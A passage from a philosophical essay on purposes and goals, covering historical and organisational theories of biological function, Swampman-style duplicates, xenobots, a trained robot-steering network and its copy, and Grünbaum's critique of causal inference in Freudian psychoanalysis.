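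Millikan's theory excludes both cases, because the split in the hose is not descended from earlier splits that multiplied by gassing people, and the rock is not descended from other rocks. But Godfrey-Smith points out that this requirement also excludes much of what animals learn, which doesn't belong to a lineage either. He discusses Fred Dretske's theory, in which learning can recruit a brain state to cause a movement because the state indicates something about the world. For example, a rat may have a brain state that occurs when a tone sounds. If the tone regularly means that food has arrived, the state may come to send the rat to the food tray. This fits Wright's definition well, since the state helps control the rat because of what it indicates, but the state need not be a copy of earlier states that did the same job.

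Garson has proposed a way to include such cases. On his theory, a trait's function can be an effect that helped it persist when others in the same population did not, even if it never reproduced. For example, some connections between nerve cells in a developing brain survive while others wither, and a connection's function can be what it did that helped it survive. Because this kind of selection can happen within one lifetime, the theory allows relief to be the function of the student's delays. If persistence is enough, one might also ask whether training a neural network is selection of this kind.

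Without some restriction, the theory would again assign functions to too many things. Hard pebbles on a beach last longer than soft ones because they resist wear, but resisting wear is not the function of their hardness. Garson requires the items to form a population, in which what happens to one member affects the chances of others. Connections in the brain meet this condition if they compete for limited resources, while the split in the hose does not compete with anything. The pebbles are more difficult to exclude because hard ones grind down their softer neighbours, so the restriction needs an account of which kinds of influence matter.

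### Functions lost and gained

Ostriches have wings partly because flight helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A theory that bases a trait's purpose on its whole history therefore seems to imply that an ostrich's wings are for flying. Capraru thinks etiological theorists have noticed this problem but not solved it.

To repair the definition, Godfrey-Smith defines a trait's function by the effects that led natural selection to maintain it *recently*. If selection has lately preserved the ostrich's wings because they help in courtship, courtship is their function and flight is not. Godfrey-Smith has an independent reason for this restriction, which might otherwise look arbitrary because the ancient flights are still among the causes of the wings. Biologists commonly distinguish a functional explanation of a trait from an evolutionary one, often citing the ethologist Niko Tinbergen.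 Wright's definition doesn't allow for this distinction, but Godfrey-Smith's does, because what maintains a trait can differ from what first established it. Allport said much the same about the banker's longing for the sea, but Godfrey-Smith still looks to the past, though only the recent past, for what maintains a trait.

A trait can also acquire a function without changing shape. Female turtles use their flippers to dig nests in the sand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this surely helps explain why flippers have persisted. On an etiological theory, digging is therefore one of their functions. It would still be odd to say that natural selection designed flippers for digging, because design would require selection to have made them better at it than they used to be.

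Etiological theorists disagree about how much selection a function requires. In a 1998 survey, Buller quotes a standard formula on which a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over alternatives because of some effect it had. He distinguishes this strong theory from a weak one, which requires only that the effect helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped the trait reappear in their descendants.

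Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies grow faster in the heat and end up smaller, which seems to be an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Small flies dry out more easily. For a population in the Middle East, the hot places are also humid, so the flies are larger in the dry places, where they need to be large. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the flies are small where small size harms them. Godfrey-Smith denies that the Middle Eastern flies' metabolism has the function of adjusting their size to the humidity. Selection never favoured it over an alternative, because there was none. On the weak theory it still seems to have that function, because it helped the flies' ancestors survive. The strong theory looks better here, because the metabolism would have produced the same response to heat whether or not it helped the flies.

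### What the plankton are after

The functions of behaviours and organs have so far raised the same problems, but Wright's example of plankton shows why a theory of function is not enough for a theory of goals. The plankton's goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, so they sink when it grows stronger and rise when it fades.

Wright attributed the advantage to oxygen, but Okasha reports that safety from predators is the leading hypothesis. Fish that hunt by sight find plankton more easily in bright water, so animals that stayed in dimmer water would have been eaten less often and left more young. The selected effect would then be safety from fish. An experimenter who shone a lamp on the surface at midnight could send the animals down to where the fish are. They would still be moving to keep the light constant, but the behaviour would fail to perform its function.

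This example raises a difficulty for Wright's own definition of a goal. The daily journey tends to keep plankton away from fish, and it occurs *because* it tends to do so, through many generations of natural selection. Safety from fish therefore meets both of his conditions, as constant light does, and should also be a goal. Keeping the goal distinct from the function requires two readings of "because". It must refer to whatever steers the animal now, which responds to light and not to fish, when we identify the goal, and to the selection that preserved the behaviour when we identify the function.

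The function of a behaviour can also differ from its goal when the behaviour is learned. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that, on Wright's definition, at least some behaviour that an animal has learned through its consequences is goal-directed. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses more often, so it comes to press because pressing tends to produce food. But Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that gives a different answer in some cases. The experimenter uses conditioning to make the food unattractive to the rat, then lets the rat near the lever again. If it presses as before, Dickinson calls the pressing a habit and not a goal-directed action. On Garson's theory, getting food could still be the function of the habit, because food established it. Dickinson's notion of a goal requires the animal to represent the outcome and how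 to get it. Even on a less demanding notion, a rat that no longer wants the food is at most trying to press the lever.

Wright thought that a function could also be a further consequence of a goal, not just something that accompanies it. Okasha finds this less clear. For example, if a bird's pecking gets it a worm and the worm nourishes it, then any advantage the bird gains from nourishment is also an advantage of getting the worm. Which of the two people call *the* function depends partly on which stage of the causal chain they pick, so they can always pick the one that is also the goal. They can't do this with light and safety from fish, because those aren't two stages of one chain.

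A selected effect and a goal can therefore differ, and Millikan and Neander could be right about functions even if the constitutive claim is false of goals. A supporter of that claim might reply that the state now steering the plankton is directed at *light* only because of how selection shaped it. If so, history would be part of what makes light the goal, but this needs a separate argument, because showing that functions depend on selection doesn't show that goals do.

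### Functions without a selective past

Some philosophers deny that even functions depend on history. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins held that the point of attributing a function is to explain what a larger system can do. On this view, the heart's function is to pump, regardless of how hearts arose, because its pumping helps explain how the body delivers oxygen and food to its tissues. Cummins suspected that earlier theories had gone wrong by making assumptions that nobody had properly defended, including the assumption that the point of attributing a function is to explain why something is there.

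Cummins's theory fits the work of physiologists much better than Wright's does, and it naturally describes what Harvey was doing. It can also allow for some malfunctions because, as Godfrey-Smith explains, it counts a heart as defective if it cannot do what other hearts do to give bodies the capacity in question. That comparison would fail if a disease stopped everyone's eyes from working, since all the eyes would be defective but none would be unusual. Neander objected to theories based on what is normal in a population for this reason. Cummins's theory is also very permissive. It gives the heart's sound a function relative to a clinic's capacity to detect heart disease, because the sound contributes to that capacity.

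Godfrey-Smith would keep both theories and apply them to different questions. Some brain cells have a fatty coating, myelin, whose function can be said to be letting signals travel efficiently over long distances. That statement could explain why the coating is there, or it could help explain how the brain performs its tasks. Only the first explanation has to mention selection. Philip Kitcher wanted to unite the theories through the idea of design, whose source can be a person or natural selection. He imagines a screw that falls into a machine and happens to make a connection the designer had not realised was necessary. For Kitcher, the screw has the function of making that connection because the machine as a whole has a design. Godfrey-Smith objects that the bodies of the fruit flies are also, as a whole, products of selection, so Kitcher would apparently have to say that their metabolism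 is *for* adjusting their size to the humidity, even though that effect is only a lucky accident.

None of this gives Cummins a theory of goals. One can analyse the role of clouds in circulating water between sea and land, but the circulation has no goal.

Defenders of organisational accounts, such as Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, keep Wright's idea that a thing is there because of what it does, but they look for the connection within a living body. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helps keep the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart. On this view an organism's parts can have functions even if the organism has no ancestors, whereas Capraru accepts that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that formed by accident would have no functions.

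Capraru cites two kinds of case that are difficult for the organisational approach. Sperm and eggs have functions, but they do not preserve the body that made them. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the approach can include them only by becoming an etiological theory. Capraru's own case is the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of mice in ways that help it to spread. The change is plainly for spreading the parasite, but it preserves neither the mouse nor the parasite inside that mouse. Both cases concern reproduction, which is easy to explain by selection. An account based on self-maintenance can cover these functions only if it treats a lineage as the system that maintains itself.

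Another approach reverses the order of explanation and defines functions by their contribution to goals. Boorse defended a theory of this kind, and Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, describe their own theory as related to his. On their theory, a trait's function is the contribution it is now disposed to make to its owner's survival and reproduction. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable contribution to a goal of an organism. On their view, every organism has the goals of survival and inclusive fitness, whatever it may want. Inclusive fitness covers the reproduction of relatives as well as the organism's own. People and some other animals have further goals, and an artefact can have a function by contributing to any of them. Requiring the contribution to be stable excludes luck of the kind that saved Russell, since smoking does not regularly save passengers.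 The leaking hose has no function either, because knocking out the scientist serves no one's goal.

Maley and Piccinini's definition therefore leaves out Wright's explanation of why a thing is there. But their theory cannot define goals by appealing to functions, because that would be circular. Treating survival as a goal of every organism also overlooks the difference shown in the plankton example. The plankton's journey up and down may contribute to survival, but survival doesn't steer it. Capraru combines this approach with an etiological one. He requires a thing's causal history to place it under a norm of contributing to certain states of whatever produced it. These are states that a system tends to reach and adjusts itself to reach, such as a pigeon's being at home. He avoids calling them goals because he does not think this tendency is enough for purpose without the right history.

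Xabier Barandiaran and Tiago Rama extend the organisational approach to behaviour. They look for the norms of an animal's behaviour in the organisation of its ways of sensing and moving, which can sustain one another much as the organs of a body do. For example, a smoker may reach for a lighter after every cup of coffee. The habit doesn't help his body survive, and none of his ancestors had it. But each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next, so given how his habits are organised, we can say that he reaches for the lighter in order to smoke. On this account, individual animals can have goals that don't derive from natural selection or survival. The account also brings back Boorse's problem, because the split in the hose persists through its own effects too. If the smoker's habit has a purpose and the split has none, self-perpetuation cannot be the whole reason. A more promising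 difference is that the smoker adjusts what he does when the lighter is missing, while the split doesn't adjust when the scientist wears a gas mask.

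## Systems with the same present and a different past

We can test the constitutive claim by holding a system's present state fixed and varying its past. If the claim is true, two systems could match in every present respect while one has a goal and the other doesn't. Philosophers have mostly run this test on imaginary duplicates of people, in debates about what mental states represent. Those debates bear on goals because a desire represents the outcome a person wants. The British philosopher David Papineau applies the constitutive claim to desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he holds that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour the ability to form it.

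### Davidson's Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the change. Davidson thought the replica would have no thoughts. It could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and he did not see how its words could mean anything. Millikan had already claimed in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes, because it would have no evolutionary history, whereas Davidson was concerned with its lack of past experience.

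Other philosophers have turned the example against historical theories. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The Swampman is physically just like Davidson, so it behaves as he would have behaved.
2. It seems to want things. For example, it makes for the dry bank and goes round a log that is in its way.
3. It has no history of selection, learning or design.
4. Therefore, wanting something does not require such a history.

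The conclusion follows only if the Swampman really wants to reach the bank, and the second step is only that it seems to. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, rejects the conclusion but explains why the appearance is hard to dismiss. A signal from a frog's eye makes the frog shoot out its tongue. If we take the signal to represent a fly in a certain place, we can predict when the tongue will catch something, however the frog came to be built that way. Papineau grants that his own accidental double might be unable to think about his wife, whom it has never met. But it would be odd to deny that the double could represent the wetness of the water or the attractions of the bank. The argument is therefore stronger for a goal such as getting dry than for one such as getting home to a particular woman.

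### What the replies cost

*On Swampkinds*, Millikan's reply in a 1996 symposium on the Swampman, argues that sciences study "real kinds", groups whose members are alike for a reason. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit their genes from common ancestors and selection removes most harmful changes. Davidson forms one real kind with the Swampman, because they have the same inner structure, and another with other humans, because they belong to the same species. It does not follow that the Swampman and other humans form a real kind. We can infer that the Swampman has a salivation reflex only from the fact that Davidson had one. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not cover the Swampman and that his states are not desires.

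Human psychology might not apply to an intelligent alien either, and the alien could still want things. To deny that the Swampman wants anything, Millikan needs the further premise that an activity counts as thinking only if it exists for a purpose. Anyone who believes the Swampman has wants will reject that premise. Her view also implies that none of his organs works properly or improperly, except relative to someone's interests. If his heart quivered and pumped no blood, he would die, just as Davidson would, but on her view the heart would not be malfunctioning.

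Organisational accounts, such as the one in Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, avoid this result. The Swampman's liver depends on his heart from the first minute, so his heart can fail by their standard.

Millikan also argues, without relying on kinds, that the Swampman's dispositions do not establish that he is looking for Davidson's wife. He would respond to her, but he would also respond to a lookalike from Australia, and he would ignore the wife if she wore a good enough disguise. To discount these cases, we would have to say which conditions are normal for him, and he has no past from which to derive an answer. If he greets her sister Elise in the garden, nothing in his present dispositions makes that a mistake. The argument is persuasive about the wife but less so about the bank, because wanting to reach that particular bank does not seem to require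 past acquaintance with it, though one could still ask whether he is after dryness, warmth or firm ground.

Karen Neander introduced a Swampcow, an accidental duplicate of a cow, in her contribution to the symposium. As Millikan reports Neander's objection, philosophers should not interfere with the biologists' definition of a species, which depends on descent. By that definition the Swampcow is not a cow, however much it looks like one. But it weighs as much as the original cow, because weight does not depend on descent. Neander's objection therefore works only if wanting grass depends on descent, as being a cow does. Millikan also asks what difference it makes to defer to biologists, and thinks that both sides must show that they are not just arguing about words.

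Papineau's earlier reply, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, compares his theory to the chemical discovery that the colourless, drinkable liquid in rivers is H2O. An imaginary world could have a different liquid, XYZ, that looked and tasted the same and satisfied thirst just as well, but this is no objection to chemistry. Similarly, Papineau argues, the states that play the part of desires in the actual world could all have selection histories, even if imaginary duplicates have states that play the same part without such histories. He accepts that if plenty of Swamppeople actually existed, they would refute his theory.

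Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student, raised a problem for this reply when he asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau agreed that killing them would be wrong. Their being conscious is not enough to explain why, because most people think cows are conscious and still eat beef. He concluded that we care about the role a desire plays, not about the history of whatever plays it. He also allowed that Swamppeople might have desires after all, depending on how the word "desire" works. If they do, then a history is not part of what it is to have a desire, even if every actual desire has one, and the constitutive claim is false.

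By 2022 Papineau had changed his mind, and now holds that the Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent" anything. He was answering Peter Schulte, who had pointed out that two properties can go together without either being the nature of the other. For example, water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but that is not what makes it water. Being H2O is a better candidate because it explains how water behaves. Schulte argued that selection history does not play this role for mental states, because a creature's present structure explains how they now behave.

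Papineau replies that the nature of a kind has to explain why the same features keep occurring together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. He thinks the same is true of systems that represent things. They evolved separately many times, yet typically share several features, such as recognising an object from different angles and adjusting their responses through learning. But he also says that nothing is an aerial insectivore without the right evolutionary past, so an accidental duplicate of a swallow could spend its life catching flies in the air and still not count as one. His argument explains well why so many animals have similar systems for pursuing goals, but it does not show that a history of selection is part of what it is for any one of them to have a goal.

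Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the objection does not need a fictitious creature. An ordinary person can want something that nobody has wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree on a starry night, wearing two carrots for horns. If nobody has had this desire before, selection cannot have favoured it for its effects. A defender of historical theories can reply that the desire combines older concepts, such as those of dancing and carrots, which do have suitable histories. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that each desire needs its own history.

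### Xenobots

Living things can also behave in ways that were never selected for. In 2021 Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues described xenobots, small clusters of cells taken from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The cells would normally have become skin, but after the researchers removed them, they formed balls and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs, which they used to swim. The balls healed when damaged, and groups of them gathered loose particles into piles. Later that year the team reported that xenobots swimming among loose frog cells pushed some of the cells into piles, and that some of the piles developed into new swimming xenobots.

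Levin emphasises that evolution never selected frog cells for making good xenobots, and he sees such cases as a reason to look for goals beyond those that natural selection has shaped. Sceptics can describe the same observations more modestly. Biologists had known for decades that this embryonic tissue turns into skin with cilia when it is cut out and left alone. Natural selection shaped the cells, their cilia and their ability to close a wound, even though it did not shape the xenobot as a whole. The researchers also supplied the loose cells from which the new xenobots formed.

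The gathering of loose cells is the clearest case of a new effect, but a new effect need not be a goal. Objects swimming in a crowded dish may push things together without having that as a goal. It would be better evidence of a goal if the xenobots changed course when researchers moved the loose cells, or went round a barrier to reach them. Healing is a more plausible goal because it restores the ball after a disturbance, but the cells' evolutionary past may explain it. Xenobots would be a counterexample to a historical theory of goals only if they pursued an outcome as assemblies and this pursuit was not explained by anything selection had shaped their cells to do.

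Some xenobots have a history of selection even as assemblies. A computer program designed the first ones, which the team described in 2020, by generating many body shapes in simulation and keeping those that moved best. The team then built some of the winning designs from skin and heart muscle cells.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett uses the example of a soft-drink machine moved between countries to examine what counts as an error. The machine, built in the United States, enters a physical state he calls Q when someone inserts a quarter. It also enters Q for some worthless slugs, and accepting them is an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same metal stock as US quarters. The machine cannot tell the two coins apart, so it enters Q for either.

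When a vending machine built to take US quarters accepts a quarter-balboa in the United States, it makes an error. Dennett thinks that in Panama accepting a quarter-balboa may be correct from the first coin, and accepting a US quarter may be the error. This depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is now its function. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although people may soon find a use for the machine. Nothing inside the machine need change in either case. It could even have a counter that still included all the American coins in its total.

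The example makes it plausible that correctness can depend on history, but it changes the machine's surroundings as well as its past. A cleaner test would use two identical machines side by side in Panama City, one that the franchise holder chose and one that arrived by mistake. A customer puts a quarter-balboa into each. On Dennett's view, only the chosen machine has correctly detected the local coin. But someone could still say that the difference lies in what the franchise holder intends now rather than in what she did earlier.

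The machine also has a function but not much of a goal. It does not look for coins or try again if one gets stuck. The intentional stance gives no reason to choose between "it wants quarters" and "it wants quarter-balboas", because both predict the same acceptances. The example therefore supports the view that history helps determine what a device is *for* and when it goes wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether a system needs a history to pursue an outcome.

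Dennett would extend his conclusion to people. Suppose someone who has spent her life among horses is moved to a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different species. She sees one and thinks "horse". Dennett's opponents, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, agree with him about the coin machine but insist that there is a definite fact about which animal she has in mind. Dennett denies that there must be such a fact. The coin machine shows that an unchanged inner state can fit two descriptions, but he and Fodor disagree about whether thoughts are like the machine's states.

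### A trained network and its copy

Suppose a company trains a neural network to steer a warehouse robot. The network receives a reward whenever the robot brings an urgent order to the door. All the urgent orders in training have red wrapping, and the network learns to steer towards red parcels. A second company then copies the network's weights onto its own robot.

Suppose a single weight *w* controls each robot's steering. The network turns left with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*wx*)), where *x* is how many metres to the left the red parcel is. Training has set *w* at 2. If the parcel is one metre to the left, the trained network and its copy both turn left with probability 0.88. This probability depends only on *w* and *x*, not on how *w* came to be 2. The same is true of a network with billions of weights, as long as both copies run on the same software and start with the same stored information.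 If they choose actions at random, one may turn left when the other turns right, but their probabilities match in every situation, including those that neither has met. On any theory that identifies goals by present behaviour and organisation, the two networks therefore have the same goals.

What counts as a malfunction may still differ between the two robots. Suppose the second company chose the network because it wants to clear every red parcel from its shelves. Both robots pick up a red parcel that is not urgent. If the first network's function is to fetch urgent orders, it has made an error, while the second has done what its owner chose it to do. Both were steering towards red parcels, so a system's goal can differ from its function, as with the plankton that follow the light and so avoid fish.

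A copy also shares some of the original's past. Papineau observes that copies of *Moby Dick* share their wording because they all derive from one original. Copied weights match for the same reason. On a theory like Millikan's, the copy can also inherit a function if what the original did helps to explain why the copy exists. This holds if the second company copied the network because it fetched parcels well. An automatic backup is a harder case, because the computer would have copied the file even if the network had been useless. The rewards still explain why the weights have their values, but they don't explain why the copy exists.

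Whether the original acquired a function in training depends on whether training is a suitable kind of selection. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use selection-based theories of content to discuss a similar question in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that training language models on people's preferences can give the models' internal states functions that concern the world, and that learning to predict text may sometimes do so too. On their view, a language model could have states that represent the world even if it never had a body or a biological ancestor.

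A copy inherits too much from the original to be a Swampman. The constitutive claim needs a third network, whose weights match by accident. Even if that network had only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, and a fair coin toss set each bit, the chance of a match would be less than 1 in 10^4,800. In practice, anyone who found two such networks with identical trained weights would rightly conclude that they had a common source.

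If the accidental network did exist, it would steer towards red parcels exactly as the others do and make the same corrections when someone moved them. A strict selection theory implies that it would still not have the goal of reaching the parcels. This is hard to accept, because the network's lack of a goal would give its owner no reason to expect different behaviour from it. It is much easier to accept that the network has no function until someone finds a use for it.

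History could still help her predict what the network will do. Papineau imagines a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. A person who knew all its causal powers would learn nothing more about them from its past, but anyone else could better understand its quirks by knowing it was built as a bicycle. Similarly, the owner might learn from the first company's training records that her robot could ignore an urgent order in blue wrapping. This would be just as useful to know about the accidental network, even though the records describe a different network's past.

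## Unconscious purposes in psychoanalysis

The robot's owner could learn from training records what her machine might do. A psychoanalyst rarely has records of a patient's childhood, and must work out the patient's current motives and how they arose mostly from what the patient says. Sigmund Freud, the Viennese doctor who founded psychoanalysis in the 1890s, held that neurotic symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue come from wishes and memories that people have *repressed*, or pushed out of awareness. If he was right, a symptom that looks pointless may serve a purpose the patient is unaware of.

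### Anna O. and the Rat Man

Freud began by following up the case of Anna O., a patient of his senior colleague Josef Breuer. Hopkins (2006), in *The interpretation of dreams*, describes how for some time she could not drink, although she was tormented by thirst. She would pick up a glass of water and then push it away. Under hypnosis she recalled that a companion had once let a dog drink from a glass, and that she had hidden her disgust. She relived the scene with great anger, and afterwards she could drink.

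Breuer makes two causal claims. He traces Anna O.'s refusal to a disgust she was not aware of, and he traces the disgust to the dog. Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps she had acquired her disgust during a childhood illness, and the dog was just the first unpleasant thing that came to mind under hypnosis. Hidden disgust would then be the present cause of her refusal, but Breuer would be wrong about its origin. Or disgust at the dog may have started her refusals, which continued out of habit after the disgust had gone, much as Allport's rats went on scratching.

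The claim that Anna O.'s refusal served a hidden aim depends on the claim about her disgust, but not on the claim about the dog. It also requires that the refusal was directed at some outcome, such as keeping an unbearable scene out of her mind or showing the disgust she had been too polite to show her companion. Otherwise, disgust might make her push a glass away automatically, just as fear can make a man's hands shake for no purpose. She could have either aim even if she had only imagined the dog. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would also require a suitable past, but it need not include a dog. Relief from disgust could also be the habit's function, as with the student's delays, whether or not she had a hidden aim.

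The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum separates the causal links in a more famous case. In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis* (2012), he discusses Ernst Lanzer, the "Rat Man" of a case history that Freud published in 1909. During his army service Lanzer heard about a punishment in which rats bore their way into a criminal's anus. He became obsessed with the thought that this would happen to the woman he later married and to his father, whom he loved and who had been dead for years. Freud's explanation has four steps:

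1. At the age of three or four, Lanzer bit someone, probably his nurse, and his father beat him for it.
2. The beating left him with a lasting hatred of his father, which he was not aware of.
3. The hatred produced an unconscious wish that his father would suffer the punishment with the rats.
4. Lanzer could not accept this wish, so he repressed it and turned it into a conscious fear. Freud called this kind of reversal reaction formation.

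Grünbaum is willing to suppose that the beating happened and that it made the boy hate his father. But he thinks the link between the beating and the hatred is no evidence that the hatred caused the obsession, which could have had a different cause.

Freud thought the obsession served to protect Lanzer from a wish he could not accept. That claim depends only on the last two steps, and it could be right even if Lanzer's hatred dated from a quarrel at the age of twenty. But Freud needed the beating as evidence, because he linked the hatred to the rats through a resemblance between a boy who bit like a rat and was beaten for it, and a punishment in which rats bite the victim.

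### Meaning and cause

Some philosophers have denied that such interpretations are about causes. The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers thought that Freud had confused connections of meaning with causal connections, and that his work was really a "psychology of meaning". The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur took a similar view in *Freud and Philosophy* (1965). Trotter (2016), in *The Debate Between Grünbaum and Ricœur*, quotes him as saying that "a motive and a cause are completely different". For Ricoeur, an analyst interprets what a patient says much as a scholar interprets a text, so psychoanalysis has more in common with history than with experimental psychology. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic reading of Freud.

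The reading fits what happens in the consulting room, where an analyst mostly listens and looks for connections. It also seems to imply that analysts need not produce statistics, which Grünbaum suspects is much of its appeal.

He replies that the word "meaning" is ambiguous. A doctor who says that a child's spots mean measles is naming their cause, while a bus driver who says that three rings of the bell mean the bus is full is explaining what people use the rings to communicate. Freud's use of the word is like the doctor's, because he regarded motives as a kind of cause and took a symptom's meaning to be the unconscious motive that produces it. To say that Anna O.'s refusal means disgust is therefore to say that disgust causes it.

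Achim Stephan objected that a symptom can also stand for what the repressed idea stands for, much as a word stands for something. Grünbaum answered that people assign meanings to words, but a thought can be about something without anyone assigning it a meaning, and that some symptoms, such as general depression, are not about anything. Even if Stephan is right, the explanation still needs a cause. If Anna O. would have refused to drink in the same way without the disgust, then the disgust is not why she refuses, even if the refusal symbolizes it well. Davidson made the same point about reasons.

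Ricoeur came to agree that psychoanalytic explanation reveals "motives that are causes", as he put it in an essay on proof in psychoanalysis published twelve years after *Freud and Philosophy*. Trotter thinks this change leaves most of Ricoeur's view intact. The analyst still helps the patient construct a story of his life, but the story now includes causal explanations. Ricoeur also held that it does not matter clinically whether the childhood scenes a patient describes took place, since the analyst is concerned with what the patient has made of them.

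This last idea is more useful to the hermeneutic side than the contrast between motives and causes was. An analyst can say that Lanzer is now protecting himself from a hostile wish, and that a scene of punishment is part of this defence, without claiming that his father ever beat him, but she cannot then say that the beating made him ill.

### Footprints and dreams

Grünbaum calls a similarity in content between two events, such as a trauma and a later symptom, a *thematic affinity*. He uses three examples from outside psychoanalysis to argue that even a close similarity never shows by itself that one event caused the other.

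A tourist sees shoe-shaped marks in the sand on an empty beach and soundly concludes that someone has walked there. She relies partly on the shape of the marks, but also on knowing that wind almost never makes such marks and that they turn up on beaches where people have walked. If wind often made them, they would be very weak evidence that someone had walked there.

In the second example, a woman called Agnes visits Fallingwater, the house Frank Lloyd Wright built in Pennsylvania. That night she dreams of a house just like it, down to the details of the rooms. She had never seen or heard of the house before that day and had never dreamt of one like it. These facts and the likeness make it reasonable to say that her visit shaped her dream.

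Grünbaum contrasts her dream with an ordinary dream about a house. He lives in a city and sees houses every day, whatever he dreams of that night, so seeing a house that day makes no difference to whether he dreams of one. He allows that he might never dream of houses if he had never seen any, but a necessary condition can be irrelevant to the question at hand. People must breathe to be paranoid, but no psychiatrist would say that a patient is paranoid because he breathes, since people without paranoia breathe too.

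Grünbaum adds another example in case the dream of a house seems to fail only because the likeness is vague. A woman sees her husband every day and sometimes dreams of him exactly as he is. Despite this close likeness, seeing him that day makes no difference to whether she dreams of him.

These examples support Grünbaum's conclusion, although they depend on how one describes the events. Suppose the husband shaved off his beard on Tuesday and was clean-shaven in her dream that night. Seeing him on Tuesday made no difference to whether she dreamt of him, but it probably affected how he looked in the dream. An analyst can reasonably reply that such details matter, but would still need to know that the husband had not appeared without a beard in the dreamer's earlier dreams. This is the kind of additional fact that Grünbaum says the analyst needs.

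Grünbaum finds the same gap in Freud's theory of transference, according to which patients act out feelings toward their analyst that they once had toward their parents. Suppose a patient quarrels with his analyst as he used to quarrel with his mother. This may show that the old quarrels still affect him, but not that they caused his illness, since many healthy people also repeat old quarrels. Freud nevertheless regarded transference as the most unshakable proof that neuroses have sexual causes.

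### A test for causal relevance

According to Grünbaum, showing that a factor *X* is causally relevant to an outcome *Y* requires a comparison. One divides a class of people or occasions into those with *X* and those without, and checks whether the frequency of *Y* differs between the two groups. The requirement is the same in medicine, physics and psychology.

The following table gives invented numbers for 1,000 men, some of whom have an obsessive fear that something terrible will happen to their father.

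| | Obsessive fear | No such fear | Total | Share with the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father beat him in early childhood | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| Father did not beat him | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

Of the 50 men with the fear, 40 (80 per cent) had fathers who beat them, but so did 80 per cent of the other men. The fear is equally common among men who were beaten and men who were not, so these figures give no reason to think that the beatings contributed to it. An analyst who treats only the men with the fear will not see this comparison, and may feel sure that the beatings caused the fear if each man's fear also resembles his punishment in some way.

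Suppose that only 2 of the 200 men in the lower row, or 1 per cent, had the fear. At that rate, there would be about 8 cases among the 800 men in the upper row, but there are 40. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and beatings never prevented the fear, the beatings would account for about 32 of the 40 cases. If we knew nothing else about one of those 40 men, the chance that a beating contributed to his fear would be about 80 per cent. But the groups may not be alike. Fathers who beat their sons may also pass on an anxious temperament, and Grünbaum agrees that a difference in frequency need not be causal.

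The table is about a possible origin of the fear. To test its present cause in the same way, someone would have to sort the men by whether they secretly hate their fathers without looking at their fears, which is difficult if the fear is the main sign of the hatred. Another option is to remove the hidden state and see whether the symptom stops. Anna O.'s recovery after reliving the scene with the dog looks like such a test, but one recovery under hypnosis could also have happened because she expected to get better. Grünbaum adds that her treatment failed in the end, which he thinks discredits the theory Breuer based on it.

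### Content as a sign of causes

People routinely infer each other's motives without tabulating evidence. If a man sings the national anthem, we assume he wanted to sing it, and we are usually right. The philosopher James Hopkins bases his defence of Freud on this ability. In *Psychoanalytic and Scientific Reasoning*, he argues that we detect the causes of people's actions by finding a match between the content of a motive and the content of an act.

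This works because we describe a desire by what would satisfy it, which is also what the desire tends to bring about. The man's wish to sing the anthem determines which words he sings and in what order. Each further match between the desire and the performance makes a coincidence less likely. Hopkins concludes that Jaspers and Ricoeur were right to look for connections of meaning and Freud was right to look for causes, because with motives people find the causes through the meanings.

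He summarises the life of a successful desire in a pattern, where *P* stands for any situation and the arrows mean "causes":

A desires that *P* → *P* → A believes that *P* → A's desire that *P* ceases to operate

Suppose a woman wants a drink of water. Her desire leads her to get one, she notices she has had it, and she stops wanting it. We can use this pattern to make predictions, which can fail at each stage. If she pours the water on the flowers, we were wrong about what she wanted. She may also spill it, or drink it without noticing and reach for the glass again. Any of these would surprise us, so Hopkins thinks we constantly test our interpretations, even when we don't realise we are interpreting. We also check them against what people tell us about their motives.

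For dreams and daydreams, Hopkins proposes a shorter pattern that leaves out the real world:

A wishes that *P* → A imagines or dreams that *P* → A's wish that *P* ceases to operate, at least for a while

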